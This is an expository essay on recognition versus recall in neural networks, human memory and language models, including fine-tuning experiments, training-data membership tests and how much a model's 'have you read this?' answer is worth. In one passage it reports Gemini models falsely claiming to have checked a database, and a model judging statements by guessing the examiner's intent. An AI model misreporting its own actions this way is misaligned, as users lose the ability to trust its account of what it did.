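Each network studied 20 items, and the researchers then tested it on 10 of them mixed with 10 lures. On average, two items shared about a fifth of their features. Familiarity scores for studied items and lures formed two wide bell curves that overlapped a good deal. In recall, most lures and some studied items scored zero, but other studied items scored far higher than any lure. Any item with a recall score above about 0.2 was certain to have been studied.

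This is roughly the contrast between familiarity and recollection in Yonelinas's model, except that recall in the hippocampal network comes in degrees and lures occasionally trigger some. But when items shared about 40% of their features, the hippocampal network could no longer keep them apart, and lures triggered recall of the features that all the items had in common.

The two networks differed most when each lure was a slightly altered copy of a studied item. The cortical network got steadily worse as the copies became closer, because whatever made the original familiar also made the copy familiar. In the hippocampal network, lures triggered almost no recall until they shared more than 60% of an item's features, and they didn't trigger enough to count as "old" until they shared more than 80%. Recall can also give the network a reason to reject a lure. If it studied "rats" and is tested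 on "rat", it may retrieve "rats" and find that the two don't match.

In another test, both networks studied pairs of items and then had to tell them from new pairings of the same items. The hippocampal network did better, but the cortical network still scored well above chance because some of its hidden units responded to features of both items at once. This result is relevant to source memory because the link between a fact and its source is also a combination.

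### Choosing between an item and its near copy

An old-or-new test is also called a *yes/no* test. In a *forced-choice* test, a person sees a studied item beside a lure and picks the one she studied. Norman and O'Reilly predicted that the cortical network would do much better on forced-choice tests than on yes/no tests when each lure was a near copy of the studied item beside it.

Suppose studied pictures are on average half a standard deviation more familiar than their copies. A yes/no test with the best criterion gives 60% correct. Choosing between a studied horse and a copy of some other picture gives 64%. But if a horse is unusually familiar, its copy will be too. The variance of the difference between them is

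$$\mathrm{Var}(S-L)=\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(L)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,L),$$

where $S$ is the familiarity of the studied item and $L$ that of the lure. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, most of the variance disappears, and comparing the horse with its own copy gives 87% correct. A small but consistent difference is enough.

The hippocampal network did no better when the studied item was paired with a similar lure. With an unrelated lure, it has two chances to choose correctly, because it can recall the studied item or recall something that rules out the lure. With a similar lure, the two kinds of recall tend to succeed or fail together, so the second chance is mostly lost. This offsets the benefit of the correlation between the item and the lure.

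The benefit was small in the original cortical network, reaching only 0.27 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable difference. It rose to 0.62 after Norman and O'Reilly varied how strongly the network learned each item and tripled the learning rate. They justify these changes on the reasonable grounds that a small network has a lot of noise from its random starting connections, while a network the size of a brain would have hardly any. Even so, the size of the effect depends on variation they added by hand.

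### Patient Y.R.

Y.R. had damage to her hippocampus that spared the cortex around it, and she was severely impaired at recalling details. If she relied on cortical familiarity, she should do badly on yes/no tests with very similar lures and fairly well on everything else. Juliet Holdstock, Andrew Mayes and colleagues gave her both kinds of test, using pictures of objects. For a picture of a horse, for example, the lures were slightly different horses.

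When the lures were similar to the studied items, Y.R. scored significantly below the healthy participants on the yes/no test and slightly above their average on the forced-choice test. On 15 yes/no and 25 forced-choice tests with less similar lures, she was on average unimpaired. Difficulty doesn't explain her low yes/no score, because healthy people found that test slightly easier than the forced-choice one, and Y.R. scored normally on eight other yes/no tests that they found harder.

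A theory based only on the difficulty of the tests would not have made this specific prediction, but the evidence for it comes from one patient. Wixted and Squire report that two later group studies, of five patients with hippocampal damage, found them impaired on every version of the test, with no special benefit from forced choice. They add that 2 of 14 healthy people in one of those studies did much better on the forced-choice test than on the yes/no test, so the patient, Y.R., may have done so too before her illness.

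Norman and O'Reilly's simulations suggest a possible reply. Removing 75% of the hippocampal network from a combined model impaired recognition more than removing all of it. The damaged network could no longer keep items distinct, so lures triggered recall, and this noise drowned out the familiarity signal. A patient with partial damage might therefore fail every test while one with more complete damage passes some. One analysis of experiments on monkeys found this pattern, but a reanalysis with other statistical methods found only a non-significant trend. Without good measurements of each patient's damage, this reply can be used to explain away almost any result.

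On balance, the evidence from patients supports the anatomical claim only weakly. Whether or not that claim holds, the simulations establish the narrower point that a network that learns in small steps with overlapping representations can provide a usable familiarity signal even if it cannot recall a single item.

### One store with two readouts

Norman and O'Reilly's networks have separate connections for familiarity and recall, but the Hopfield network uses the same connections for both. Calculating its energy gives familiarity, and letting its units settle gives recall. A computational model from 2009 bases a theory of human recognition on this idea. It stores memories in a single network, and two independent retrieval processes use them, one for familiarity and one for recollection. The processes differ in how many patterns they can handle, how they respond to sparse or similar patterns,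 and the shape of their ROC curves. Together they reproduce results from tests of single items and of pairs.

This weakens the case for inferring two memory stores from experiments that find two kinds of signal, recollection and familiarity. The model shows only that one store would be enough, not that people have just one. A patient who loses recollection but keeps familiarity fits two stores more naturally, although damage to one retrieval process could have the same effect.

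The timing of the readout may also matter. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* compares two familiarity signals in such a network, the energy and its rate of change. Both fade quickly after the stimulus appears, so information about whether a pattern is old can disappear before anything uses it.

### What a language model resembles

McClelland and colleagues call a network *monolithic* if it keeps its knowledge in the same connections that do the processing and has no separate system for quickly learning particular inputs. The description predates today's chatbots but fits a language model's weights well. Training mixes documents on many subjects and changes the weights a little at each step, as interleaved learning requires. In this respect the weights resemble the cortex in the theory, but with no counterpart to the hippocampus.

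The context window holds recent text exactly, so it serves part of the hippocampus's function. The analogy is loose, because the window doesn't rebuild events from fragments, and nothing replays its text into the weights during the conversation.

Unlike Norman and O'Reilly's cortical network, a language model can also reproduce some passages word for word, so one store with two readouts is the closer comparison. Log-likelihood corresponds to the energy, because it adds up a small effect of training over many tokens. Continuing a passage is more like settling into a stored pattern, because the model has to get each successive token right.

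Suppose training on a 50-token passage raises the probability of each token from 0.50 to 0.55. The whole passage becomes about 117 times as probable, which may be enough to detect. Yet if the model samples tokens from these probabilities, its chance of producing the passage exactly is about one in ten trillion. A passage could thus leave a trace useful for recognition long before the model could recite it, and researchers can test this by tracking recognition and recitation during training.

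The numbers from the Hopfield network do not apply to language models. A new random pattern has an average energy of zero, so the criterion is easy to set. New texts have no common baseline, because a standard legal notice is far more predictable than a poem, and the difference can easily exceed a factor of 117. There is also no formula for calculating the number of texts a language model can recognise from the model's size.

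The learning rules also differ. Each connection in a Hopfield network is a sum over the stored patterns, so their order leaves no trace. In a language model, each training step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, so changing the order of the documents generally changes the result. The weights could therefore contain some record of the order, but that doesn't mean that anyone, especially the model itself, could read it out.

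In all of these networks, the familiarity signal is useful only if something reads it. Bogacz and colleagues had to add neurons to do this, while Norman and O'Reilly measured sharpness themselves and said they didn't know how other parts of the brain would. People report feelings of familiarity, but according to LibreTexts' *Familiarity and Recognition Memory*, a textbook chapter that O'Reilly co-wrote, nobody has identified the mechanism that gives them access to such a signal. A language model would need some such mechanism for its familiarity with a text to affect whether it answers "yes, I have read that", and learning to predict the next token doesn't obviously supply one.

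## Language models taught invented facts

The gap between recognition and recall in a Hopfield network is easy to measure because researchers store every pattern themselves. To look for the same gap in a language model, they also need to know exactly what text it was trained on. They usually take a model that has finished its main training and train it a little further, or *fine-tune* it, on sentences that cannot have appeared in its earlier training data.

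### Recognising a sentence and completing it

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) did this with 19 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. The models are small by today's standards and had no training as assistants, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it tests recognition and recall on the same sentences.

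Orhan trained the models on 600 sentences from blog posts that were too recent to be in their original training data. He paired each training sentence with a lure and compared the model's *loss* on the two. Loss is the negative log-likelihood, usually averaged over the tokens, so a lower loss means that the text is more predictable to the model. If the training sentence had the lower loss, Orhan counted it as recognised. In the recall test, the model received the first half of a sentence and had to supply the rest.

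After one exposure, almost all the models recognised the studied sentences with very high accuracy, better than people did in a similar 1967 experiment. After two, their recognition was close to perfect. Recall took more training. No model came near perfect recall after one exposure, the best did very well after two, and most needed three.

Recognition stayed accurate even when the lure was the studied sentence with one word changed, such as "duty" for "obligation". As in Norman and O'Reilly's forced-choice tests, pairing a sentence with a near copy can reveal even a faint trace of training. But these lures were all machine-edited versions of human-written sentences, and a model might prefer the original wording without having studied it. Orhan's main test avoided this problem by drawing studied sentences and lures at random from the same blogs.

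Orhan also trained the models on strings of 25 random words. After one exposure, the models had a lower loss on these strings than on ordinary English sentences they had not studied. This was partly because training on random words had raised the loss on ordinary English. The loss on a text therefore depends on the model's other recent training as well as on whether the model was trained on the text.

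To test retention, Orhan continued training a model on news articles after it had trained on the sentences three times. Recall dropped steeply over about the first ten weight updates and then declined slowly, while recognition held up much better. For strings of random words, recall fell to chance after about ten updates, but the model still assigned higher probability to the strings it had trained on than to new ones, so the weights kept a signal of familiarity after the model could no longer recall the content.

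Orhan saw that signal by calculating and comparing the losses, but never asked a model whether it had seen a sentence before.

### Accepting a fact before producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, questioned the models in words. They invented 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact in different ways and fine-tuned open models on those sentences, using a smaller and a larger size of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

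In the generation test, a model had to answer a question such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" In the verification test, it had to judge a proposed answer to the question. The researchers sometimes asked whether the answer was correct and sometimes whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree would not help. The models never saw either kind of question in training.

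A model that accepts everything will accept every true statement, so the researchers scored verification by *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to true and false statements:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})+P(\text{reject}\mid\text{false})}{2}.$$

A model that accepts every statement scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The models were also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether they had merely learned to agree whenever the name came up. Their accuracy on such questions stayed close to its level before fine-tuning.

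In all eight models, verification improved before generation did. For a time, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct well above chance, but almost never named the cure when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in the larger models, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4. The loss on the training sentences did not reveal the gap, and could fall smoothly while it opened and closed.

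The capacity argument for Hopfield networks would lead us to expect this order. The verification question also gives the model more information, because it contains both the disease and the drug.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined gradually and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, even though verification declined less.

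This is compatible with Orhan's retention results, even though they used loss to measure recognition. Orhan tested only whether a studied sentence had a lower loss than a lure, and the studied sentence's loss can rise a lot and still stay below the lure's. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that further training damages a model's ability to produce what it learned more than its ability to recognise it.

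### When a fact changes

In the last stage of the experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the cure named in every training sentence with a different invented drug and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models switched to the new drug and almost never named the old one. In the verification test, however, they accepted both.

The models' answers look as if they came from a store in which the newest entry is the easiest to reach but nothing marks the older one as out of date. A box of undated address cards works this way if each new card goes on top. Someone who looks up a friend will read out the address on the top card, but if she is asked whether the friend lives at the old address, she will find a card with that address and answer yes.

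Participants in Jacoby's exclusion test made a similar mistake when they found a word familiar but did not recollect where they had met it.

This evidence is suggestive, but it does not settle whether the models lacked any record of the order. Davidson and colleagues point out that none of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. A disease can have two cures, so a reader with a perfect memory of both sets of sentences might reasonably accept both answers. The switch in generation shows that the weights responded in some way to the order of training. They may hold a more detailed trace of it that doesn't affect the models' verdicts.

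### Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The models in these experiments were small, and they learned the facts after their main training. To see whether larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship models of OpenAI and Google at the time. They asked for NBA basketball scores, winning Mega Millions lottery numbers and daily closing values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, all from 2002 to 2024. They then asked the models to judge the correct value and a slightly altered one. The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact for the largest model in each family.

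| Model | Produced the correct value | Accepted the correct value | Rejected the altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |

Both models were better at verifying values than at generating them. They could do neither for the oldest and least reported events. With more coverage they could verify the value, and with still more they could also generate it. This pattern fits the fine-tuning results, but news coverage is only a stand-in for exposure, because nobody outside the two companies knows how often a particular score appeared in the training data.

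GPT-5.4 also accepted 36% of the altered values, which is a lax criterion in signal detection terms. When it reasoned for longer, it accepted more of the true values (90%) and slightly more of the altered ones (39%), but it did not produce more correct answers.

As a real-world counterpart to the changed facts, they used the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart whose positions change weekly. They asked models whether a given song had held a given position in a given week. The odds that a model correctly rejected a wrong song were roughly 40% lower if the song had held that position a week or so earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence about source than the fine-tuning experiment, because the date of a chart is part of the fact, not a record of when the model learned it. A song that was third last week is also probably still near the top,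 which makes the false statement nearly true.

A model can judge a statement by guessing the examiner's intentions instead of using memory. In one answer about a lottery draw in 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in questions of this kind usually come from real records, and accepted the numbers. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers for so old a draw were probably made up to test it, and rejected them. Gemini models also often confabulated, in the narrow sense used for amnesic patients, by claiming to have checked a database when, as far as the researchers know, they had no means of searching the web.

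A similar gap appears with ordinary encyclopedia facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text of the page up to the point where the fact appears, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of the facts. When the models answered plain questions without reasoning first, they failed on 25–33%. Models also struggled to name the subject of a fact when given the rest, but they picked the right name from a list as easily as they picked answers to questions asked in the usual direction.

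The gap is exaggerated because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two cued tasks, but as known only if it answered all four plain questions correctly. A model with an independent 92% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 72% of the time. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, whereas it did not help Davidson's models produce more answers. The kind of fact may explain the difference, because a model has little to reason from when asked for an index's closing value on one day in 2009. It may also matter that Calderon compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson compared a little reasoning with somewhat more.

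### Whether a statement is true and whether one has read it

In the fine-tuning experiment, the models had read every true statement about the invented facts, at least in some wording, and none of the false ones. So a model could have scored well by judging either truth or familiarity, and the results would look the same. Outside the experiment, many true statements are new to a model, such as the sum of two long numbers that nobody has added before, and much of what it has read is false or fictional.

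*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases using statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and had probably occurred in training data. Others used names that the researchers had generated and checked against the web, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The researchers estimated familiarity from the average probability that a model gave to the tokens naming the subjects of each statement. The table shows the results for one of their 21 models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

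| Statements about | True | False | Fictional | Newly invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 24.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| Medicines | 38.5% | 37.0% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Meanings of words | 10.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

False statements scored almost as high as true ones, which is less striking given that about half the statements in each group were negations. "Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" is false and its negation is true, so if the averages cover both forms, the two groups contain much the same pairings of names. The last two columns are more informative. Neither Bikini Bottom nor Norminsk exists, but for cities the fictional statements scored about nine times as high as the invented ones. The measure seems to follow how well known the names are, whatever the statement claims about them.

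Familiarity also affected judgements of truth. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements about cities before a question, a typical model stopped accepting about half the true statements it had previously accepted. After 100 fictional statements, it stopped accepting 27%. The meaningless names in the invented statements may simply have made "neither true nor false" look like the expected answer. The researchers note that they could not observe the training data, so their measure is only a proxy for exposure.

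Familiarity can therefore be high for a false statement, and whether a model judges a statement true is a poor guide to whether it has read it. In the case of the changed facts, the models were wrong to accept the old drug if they were judging which drug was the current cure. But if they had been asked whether they had read that a drug such as Hoibalbali cures the disease, "yes" would have been correct for both the old drug and the new one.

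An experiment could separate the two abilities by training a model on sentences that present some invented claims as myths, then asking it which claims are true and which appeared in its training data. None of these four studies included the second question, so a model could pass all their tests and still have to guess whether it had read a particular sentence.

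## One document inserted into a language model's training

The experiments on invented facts concentrated a model's training on small sets of sentences, so they don't show what a model retains of an ordinary document that appears once among billions of tokens of other text. A high log-likelihood isn't enough to show that the model retained the document, because the document may just be easy to predict. The model has to be compared with a copy trained identically except without that document.

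Most tests of training membership have had no such copy. Researchers have often treated text from before a model's training cutoff as seen in training and later text as unseen, but the two sets also differ in topic and style. Classifiers that don't use the model have beaten published membership tests on such sets by detecting these differences.

### The same training stage, run twice

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, one trained with inserted documents and one without. The Allen Institute for AI trained the original on 4 trillion tokens and then on a further 50 billion in a shorter stage. It published the data, the model as it stood between the two stages, and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore rerun the second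 stage with the same data in the same order, apart from the documents they inserted. They replaced 24,081 of the stage's roughly 12.2 million chunks of 4,096 tokens (0.2%) and used the institute's own run as the comparison.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly papers from arXiv (a website where scientists post their papers), Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally predictable to the model before the second stage began. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out, so the inserted and held-out documents differed only by chance.

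The main results use 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had probably never trained on. The researchers checked this by searching the released training data for overlaps of at least 40 words, then inserted one document from each pair exactly once. They used most of the other pairs to study repeated insertion and edited versions of pages already in the data.

Let $L(d)$ be the average log-likelihood per token of a document $d$. The document's *gain* is the difference between its score under the rerun and under the institute's run:

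$$\tau(d)=L_{\text{rerun}}(d)-L_{\text{released}}(d).$$

Banaei and colleagues estimated the effect of insertion by subtracting the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain and averaging the differences over all pairs.

Subtracting the released model's score removes the effect of how predictable a document already was. Subtracting the partner's gain removes the rerun's general effect on documents of that kind, which was large.

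### The trace of a single exposure

One exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 nats (natural-log units) per token. This makes each token about 2% more probable, so a token with a probability of 0.500 rises to about 0.511. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, these increases multiply to make the whole text roughly four billion times as probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly leaves a trace on average.

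Determining whether the model trained on one particular document is much harder. The difference in gain between partners had a standard deviation of 0.031, larger than the average effect. With the exact comparison model, the gain separated inserted from held-out documents with an AUC of 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues set the criterion so that only 1% of held-out documents passed, they detected 3.8% of the inserted ones.

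They then repeated the test with less suitable comparison models and with none. Guessing would catch 1% of the inserted documents.

| Model used for comparison | AUC | Inserted documents caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same stage, same order, no insertions | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Same stage, data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The model before the stage began | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None, log-likelihood alone | 0.519 | 1.4% |
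| None, best of the tests tried | 0.566 | 1.6% |

The last two rows apply to a chatbot asked whether it has read a document, because it has no second copy of itself for comparison. The best test without a comparison model measured how far each token's log-probability was above or below the value the model expected at that point in the text, and its results stayed within 0.07 of chance.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, gave somewhat better scores. It compared texts from the training data of OLMo 2 models with new texts of similar quality, date and vocabulary. The best of 18 membership tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of the best tests compares a text's log-likelihood with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. It averaged 0.63 on the 1B model here, while a similar test scored 0.517 on Banaei's pairs. As Banaei and colleagues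 point out, Shi and colleagues did not match the texts on predictability, so part of the higher score may reflect how hard the texts were to predict. Curated mathematics problems were also much easier to detect than other material. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used training texts that differed in kind from the new ones, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

Detection also depends on the criterion. Using a separate criterion for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the arXiv papers. The average effect of insertion was about the same for both (0.025 and 0.023), but it varied far more among the arXiv papers.

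Evidence that is almost useless for one document adds up quickly over several. With the exact comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the insertions in about four trials out of five. When the researchers compared the average score of 20 inserted documents with that of 20 held-out ones, the AUC was 0.99. A publisher with a large archive and suitable new texts for comparison can therefore detect training on its work much more reliably than an author with one essay can.

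### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The average effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. Detection improved more slowly, because adding copies also made the effect vary more between papers.

| Copies inserted | Effect in nats per token | Caught at 1% false alarms |
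|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

Most papers became detectable between four and eight exposures, at least to someone who had the exact comparison model. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each level and one or two held-out papers set the criterion.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch with randomly chosen texts inserted between 0 and 256 times. In a model with 8 billion weights, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had a clearly higher log-likelihood than passages left out. Word-for-word continuation of inserted and left-out passages differed only at 16 or more copies. The Hopfield network would lead us to expect this order, with a usable familiarity signal well before recall.

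A trace also fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues compared copies of the two models saved every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 updates had an initial effect of 0.084, of which 21% remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022 but kept 82%. The early documents had a stronger initial effect because training changes the weights in smaller steps as this stage goes on. But they also had longer to fade, so about 0.018 remained in both cases.

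The strength of a document's trace in the finished model is not enough to tell whether the document appeared early or late in training. Huppert and Piercy's Korsakoff patients had a similar difficulty telling pictures they had seen often from pictures they had seen recently.

The cancellation depends on this training schedule. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of a model's training, the finished model had not memorised them.

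The trace also survived training the model to behave as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the institute's full post-training recipe, in which the model learns from sample answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for correct ones. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The ranking of documents by trace strength changed a good deal, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between a pair's effect before and after post-training.

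### Papers that gained without being in the data

The rerun also raised the log-likelihood of documents that had not been inserted. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 nats per token on average, nearly twice the 0.023 gap between inserted papers and their partners. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065, and it would have gained roughly two thirds of that even if the coin flip had left it out. A separate group of arXiv papers that were never candidates for insertion gained 0.044. Held-out Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts gained only 0.011 and 0.007, respectively.

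The likely reason is that arXiv papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Training on a paper adjusts the weights to predict its notation, citation style and scientific phrasing, and the model uses the same weights to predict every other paper. Changes that help with many documents accumulate, as they do in interleaved learning, so thousands of insertions shifted the model's predictions towards scientific papers in general.

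Banaei and colleagues do not claim that the gain is proportional to the amount of similar text, and among the smaller sources it did not follow the number of tokens inserted. The rerun used different hardware settings from the original, which could account for part of the shift. Data order cannot explain the shift, since two official runs with different orders differed by only 0.0001 on average.

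A paper can become more familiar to a model because the model trained on similar papers. People, too, sometimes mistake new items for ones they have studied when the two are similar. In *Age-related increases in false recognition*, young adults called 66% of the pictures of concrete objects they had studied "old", along with 12% of similar lures and 2% of unrelated new pictures. The gains in the OLMo 2 experiment fell in the same order, with 0.065 for inserted papers, 0.042 for similar papers left out and 0.007 for Stack Exchange posts left out.

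García-Rueda, Poch and Campo (2022), in *Forgetting Details in Visual Long-Term Memory*, showed students 1,440 pictures of objects, with either two or six from each category, to vary how much similar material they studied. After 20 minutes or a day, the students judged whether test pictures were old, similar to something they had studied, or new.

| Pictures studied in the category | Called "old" when studied | Called "old" when similar but never seen |
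|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 13% |
| 6 | 52% | 45% |

Studying more pictures of the same kind made people more willing to call any picture of that kind "old", but it raised false alarms far more than hits. With six pictures in the category, people could hardly tell a studied object from a similar one. They made these errors even though they could answer "similar" on the test.

The comparison is limited because people can reject a lure when they recollect the item it resembles, and a log-likelihood provides no such check. The arXiv papers also kept an advantage over their partners about as large as that of documents from other sources. The similar material made the papers harder to detect mainly because it raised the log-likelihood of some held-out papers much more than that of others.

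*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) supports the view that training on the exact text still has an effect of its own. In one experiment, a ninth copy of a passage remained detectable in a small language model whose training data already contained eight identical copies. The language model scored 0.74 on a measure of detection, while image models scored only 0.03. A model's familiarity with a text thus seems to be the sum of contributions from the text itself and from related texts, and the total alone doesn't show how much came from each.

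A test for training data can badly mislead anyone who chooses the wrong comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had trained on. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers doesn't help, because they all share the same bias.

### Exact copies and famous lines

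Outside such an experiment, nobody decides how many copies of a text a model will train on. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted them. The developers of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, have published their main training data, and a public index gives the exact number of times a string of words occurs in each collection. The index misses copies with different punctuation, so the counts are minimums.

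Nik Khah took 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Frankenstein*, and tested them on two families of models trained on different collections of text. A sentence could be common in one collection and rare in the other, and the two counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Nik Khah could therefore give each sentence to a model from each family and test whether it was more predictable to the model whose training data had more copies. Using the same sentence for both models cancels out most of the effect of its own difficulty. Nik Khah compared each sentence only with others from the same book, so that one family being generally better at predicting Melville or Austen would not be mistaken for memory.

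The trace was faint. For models with about 7 billion weights, the rank correlation between the difference in number of copies and the difference in loss was −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. For models with about 13 billion weights, it was −0.07, which could be due to chance. In both cases, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation.

An ordinary membership test gave a similar result. Nik Khah used the loss of OLMo 2 1B to distinguish sentences in its training data from new ones, most of which were made by replacing one word with a near-synonym. If the test detected exposure, the AUC should rise with the number of copies.

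| Copies of the sentence | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 |
| 10–99 | 0.59 |
| 100–999 | 0.57 |
| About 1,200 (median of twelve famous lines) | 0.83 |

It rose only in the last row. The slight fall before that is within the margin of error, and twelve lines are too few to locate the turning point precisely.

The famous lines raise a different problem, because a line that is common in one collection is also common in the other. All twelve had more copies in the OLMo data than in the Pythia data, and the ratio varied much less than it did for ordinary sentences. Nik Khah therefore could not vary exposure while keeping the sentence the same. A high probability for a Dickens opening might come from the copies themselves or from other text related to a famous line, such as allusions and near quotations. Exposure has hardly any detectable effect in these models below about a thousand copies, and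 above that its effect can't be separated from the effect of fame.

Nik Khah's data also show why log-likelihood alone is a poor guide to whether a sentence was in the training data. OLMo 2 1B had a median loss of 4.23 nats per token on sentences from the novels, which were in its training data, and 3.57 on plain modern sentences written for the study. Judging by loss alone, one would have mistaken the new sentences for the training data. The difference of 0.66 is about thirty times the average effect of one insertion in Banaei's experiment.

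In the pairs that differed by one word, the author's original wording had the lower loss more than 90% of the time, by about 0.4 nats per token. The gap was much the same whether the original appeared once or a hundred times, so the lower loss came from the original word fitting better. This confirms the doubt about Orhan's near-copy lures.

Differences between the tests may explain why Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers after eight exposures while Nik Khah found almost nothing after hundreds. Banaei and colleagues had the exact comparison model, and their papers were often thousands of tokens long, whereas Nik Khah's sentences had at most 16 words. The eight copies of each paper also fell within the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, while the copies of a novel are scattered over trillions. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker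 trace when the training data was larger.

Nik Khah notes that the conclusion might not hold for larger models and reports a first sign of this. When the famous lines were included, the gap between originals and altered sentences grew with the number of copies in the 13-billion-weight model but not in the smaller ones. Shi and colleagues' scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights but were no higher at 32 billion.

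### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose a chatbot answered "yes" to "have you read this?" whenever its familiarity signal passed some criterion. How much should a user learn from the answer? If the signals of old and new texts form two bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the distance between them:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}).$$

An AUC of 0.57, the best that Banaei and colleagues obtained without a comparison model, gives a $d'$ of about 0.25. An AUC of 0.767 gives about 1.03. With a neutral criterion, $d'$ also fixes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then says how far a "yes" should move the user's belief:

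$$\frac{P(\text{read}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{not read}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{read})}{P(\text{not read})}\times\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

If a user thinks a text has a 10% chance of being in the training data, the odds are 1 to 9. With $d'=0.25$, the hit rate is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 45%, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.22 and raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

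| Signal | AUC | $d'$ | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banaei, best test without a comparison model | 0.57 | 0.25 | 12% | 8% |
| Shi, best average | 0.68 | 0.66 | 16% | 6% |
| Banaei, exact comparison model | 0.767 | 1.03 | 20% | 5% |

A stricter criterion makes each "yes" worth more and makes it rarer. With the exact comparison model and 1% false alarms, a "yes" would move 10% to about 30%, but the answer would be "no" for 96% of the documents that really were inserted. (Two equal bell curves with a $d'$ of 1.03 would catch about 10% of them. The actual 3.8% shows that the equal-variance assumption is too generous at strict criteria.)

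The user's starting estimate matters far more than the signal. If she is already 95% sure that a famous novel was in the training data because she knows what such models train on, a "yes" with $d'=0.25$ raises her confidence only to 96%.

These figures are a guide to what a model could report, but not an upper limit on it. The tests use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Banaei and colleagues did not examine the model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing a text. These activations might contain a trace that doesn't show clearly in the output.

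In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to detect training exposure from the activations of models whose training texts they knew or could infer. For Qwen2-7B, the best probe separated older Wikipedia text from newer text with an AUC of 0.78, much better than a classifier that used only the wording. However, older and newer texts can also differ in ways unrelated to exposure, and a probe could use those differences. For the open model Tulu 3, the researchers could compare texts from its post-training data with texts left out of it. There the best probes reached AUCs of only 0.553 on one set of texts and 0.605 on another, hardly better than tests on output probabilities.

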